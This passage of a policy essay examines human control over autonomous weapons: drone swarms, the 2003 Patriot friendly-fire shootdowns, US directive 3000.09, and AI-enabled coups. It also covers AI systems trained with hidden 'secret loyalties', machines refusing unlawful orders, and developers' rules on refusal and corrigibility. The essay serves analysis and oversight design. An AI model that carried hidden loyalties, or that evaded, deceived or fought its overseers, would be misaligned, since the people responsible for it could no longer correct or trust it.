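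The pilots of Lasar's Group keep more control because they line up every strike. Ukrainian cargo drones work similarly. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, the drones fly there as a group, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

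Jamming makes it harder to keep a person involved in the last few minutes of an attack. When a drone loses its link to the operator, it can abandon the attack or continue alone, and if an army's drones always abandon the attack, many attacks will fail. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can already find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December.

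### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A person who has the final decision may still fail to correct the machine. Patriot, an American air-defence system, detects and classifies objects in the air. It can recommend that its crew fire, or fire automatically unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the computer had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising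 false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its course was changing.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, described the second case in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April a Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and hit a US Navy F/A-18. The people in charge had meant to decide themselves whether to fire, but had forgotten, or not known, that the battery had earlier been set to fire without their order.

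The crew in the first case had a veto but almost no basis for using it, because their evidence came from the same system that had made the mistake. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have given them. If they had refused to fire and the computer had been right, they could have been killed. Automation bias partly explains why they fired, but even a careful person might have done the same.

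In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the systems had observed friendly aircraft perhaps millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare mistake was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with apparent success, and slower procedures might have let some of them through.

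An operator who confirms targets for a swarm could be in a similar position. If ten drones each find a target in the same minute, the operator has six seconds to review each one, and sees it through the camera and software of the drone that proposed it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. It also calls for rigorous testing under realistic conditions, and for training and procedures suited to each system. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The directive exempts some human-supervised defences like Patriot, because people can't react fast enough to a mass missile attack.

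"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. In a paper for a 2018 United Nations meeting, the US government explained that human judgment requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. By this standard, a commander who understands a swarm well and sends it to attack a defined area may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody confirms the individual targets.

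The Pentagon divides weapons into three levels, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches to the usual scheme for oversight. A semi-autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to having a person in the loop, an operator-supervised weapon has a person on the loop, and the third level is an autonomous weapon without such supervision. A swarm can move between these levels during one mission. For example, an operator-supervised swarm becomes unsupervised if its operator loses the radio link.

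On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline was 3 September, so a new text may already have replaced the 2023 version. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

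Congress may write the central phrase into law, and a presidential memorandum could not then remove it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, along with a requirement that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility". But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like.

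Diplomacy has produced even less detail. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Being "involved" could mean confirming each target or merely ordering the launch, and the published wording does not specify who the human should be.

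### One approval for many strikes

Kupriienko defends group approval by comparing it with artillery. In his example, a commander sends ten drones to find and destroy tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area, which NATO calls a "kill box". Whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are there, just as they would before firing Grad rockets. The drones follow priorities people set, so the commander remains responsible.

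This argument is reasonable, within limits. Armies have long approved attacks without approving each explosion. A Grad launcher can scatter 40 rockets across an area, and ten drones that look for tanks might well kill fewer bystanders. One careful decision about an area may also be better than ten hurried confirmations, given how the Patriot crew and the testers of coding agents behaved.

A commander can be responsible for a strike without controlling it. Rockets land roughly where someone aimed them, and the commander can know in advance how widely they scatter. Drones that search for targets can hit anything their software classifies as a tank, even if it is actually a tractor. Suppose each of ten drones identifies its target correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, about two attacks in five will include at least one wrong strike. In practice the drones run the same software,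 so one misleading sight, such as a row of farm vehicles under netting, could cause all of them to make the same mistake.

The situation can also change after approval. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A rocket can't be recalled, but it lands within a minute or two. A drone may fly for 25 minutes, during which a family could drive into the area. If nobody can intervene in the swarm, the commander can't act on a telephone call reporting the family. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that once communications start to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences.

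How much one approval controls therefore depends on what the commander knows about the area. A commander who sends drones against an isolated trench occupied only by soldiers has made almost every important decision. In a village, the same order leaves the software to distinguish combatants from civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that governments limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of such attacks, and that people be able to intervene in time. Approving a group attack can amount to real control of its strikes under limits like these, but not if the order is to search a large inhabited area for hours.

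### Obedient machines under a bad commander

Better control of the drones does not protect people the commander wants to harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how obedient machines could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Even dictators have needed soldiers to carry out their orders and officials to run the state, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which robots built to obey whoever is in command would have attacked, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

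Davidson and colleagues think a leader could stage a coup without replacing a whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way. They also worry about secret loyalties, where someone who helps build an AI system trains it to serve them while it appears to serve its lawful users. Finally, they worry that a small group might have sole access to AI that could plan a coup or attack other people's computers.

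The strongest practical objection is that today's drones still depend on people to charge, load, repair and launch them, and any of these people could refuse. The OFFSET commander could command a hundred robots alone but needed a team to get them into the air. One person is therefore not close to being able to carry out a coup with drones.

But the protection weakens gradually as crews shrink, long before an army is fully robotic. If each member of a drone crew has an independent 20% chance of refusing a criminal order, the chance that at least one refuses is 87% in a crew of nine, 49% in a crew of three (as in Swarmer's missions), and 20% with a single operator. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers influence one another. A smaller crew is also easier for a leader to fill with loyal people. An army short of soldiers has good reason to reduce its crews, and Ukraine's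 reasons are defensive, but the same software would be just as useful to someone planning a coup.

Davidson and colleagues recommend putting rules and technical safeguards in place before governments depend on such systems. They say military AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Control should be spread widely enough that no small group commands a decisive force, and independent experts should check the systems for secret loyalties. Records of how people use the most capable systems would help others notice a coup attempt early.

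Splitting authority and keeping records both have limits. Two people can confirm an order to deploy drones inside the country, but there isn't time for a second officer to approve the response to each incoming missile. It makes more sense to split authority over only a few decisions, such as domestic deployment and any change to whom the machines obey. Logs help only if they identify who gave each order, which the OFFSET system did not do, and only if someone outside the commander's control keeps a copy. Even then, logs might not deter a leader who expects to choose the judges in any later trial.

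### Refusing unlawful orders

The remaining protection is for the machine to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for want otherwise. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. It treats government use as especially important because an official with enough AI henchmen would no longer need the consent of human staff.

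Soldiers already have a similar duty. They must generally obey orders, but must refuse manifestly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A drone with this rule would be safer for everyone its commander might attack. It would also be less fully under command, because it would not carry out every order.

The severity of this loss depends on how well the machine recognises unlawful orders. Suppose a swarm receives 10,000 lawful orders and ten unlawful ones. If it refuses 90% of the unlawful orders but also 1% of the lawful ones, it refuses 109 orders, of which only nine are unlawful. Commanders would soon come to expect refusals to be mistakes and would demand a way to override them. If the swarm instead refuses only orders that seem manifestly unlawful, it might catch five of the ten and wrongly refuse just one lawful order. Five of its six refusals would then be correct, so an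 army could accept this rule even though it misses half of the unlawful orders.

Enemies could also exploit the rule. If drones are programmed not to attack anything marked as a hospital, an enemy can paint the mark on an ammunition store. Human soldiers respond to this trick in different ways, but a thousand drones running the same program would probably all respond alike. In a coup, an error in how that program applies the law would affect every drone, so no unit would dissent. A ruler who controls the legislature could also legalize the order before giving it.

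Refusing an order is different from resisting correction. A drone that won't fire on a crowd is still corrigible if it lands when ordered to and lets engineers inspect it or switch it off. Most of the conflict between safety and command disappears if machines may refuse to act but may never fight, deceive or evade the people responsible for them.

If a machine that can refuse orders can also be retrained, a commander who controls the training can train it to stop refusing and give the order again. Refusal therefore protects people only as long as the commander can't change the machine alone, so splitting authority over software changes is probably more important than splitting it over ordinary orders. The power to override mistaken refusals also needs to belong to someone other than the person who gave the order.

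### The developers' rules

AI developers have begun to settle these questions for their own models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) bases how its models should behave on faithfulness to human intent. The models should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but follow them only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and remain subject to human oversight.

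Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses coups more directly. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Claude may only object openly. It should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent its own correction, and it should stop when its legitimate overseers tell it to. This is close to the combination of refusal and corrigibility described above, and it has the same weakness, because Anthropic controls the training.

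Neither document necessarily governs an armed drone. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that in the Pentagon's drone contest OpenAI would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, with no authority over targets. A model that translates orders could still refuse to pass one on, but the commander could bypass it by typing the order.

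People also disagree about whether a company should set these limits at all. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon wanted to use commercial AI models on classified networks without usage restrictions, while Anthropic demanded guarantees against autonomous weapons use without human oversight. An elected government can fairly object to a supplier deciding which of the government's lawful orders a machine will carry out. But a government that can remove every restriction in private can also remove those that protect people from its own leaders. Limits written into law that courts or legislators can check would address both concerns better than a company's policy or a minister's discretion.

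In November 2026 leading AI developers argued publicly about a larger transfer of authority, from humanity to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over decision-making power. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its report.

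Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how much to delegate. For example, a swarm of armed drones that searches a village for enemy soldiers is completing a task, but it is also deciding whom to kill.
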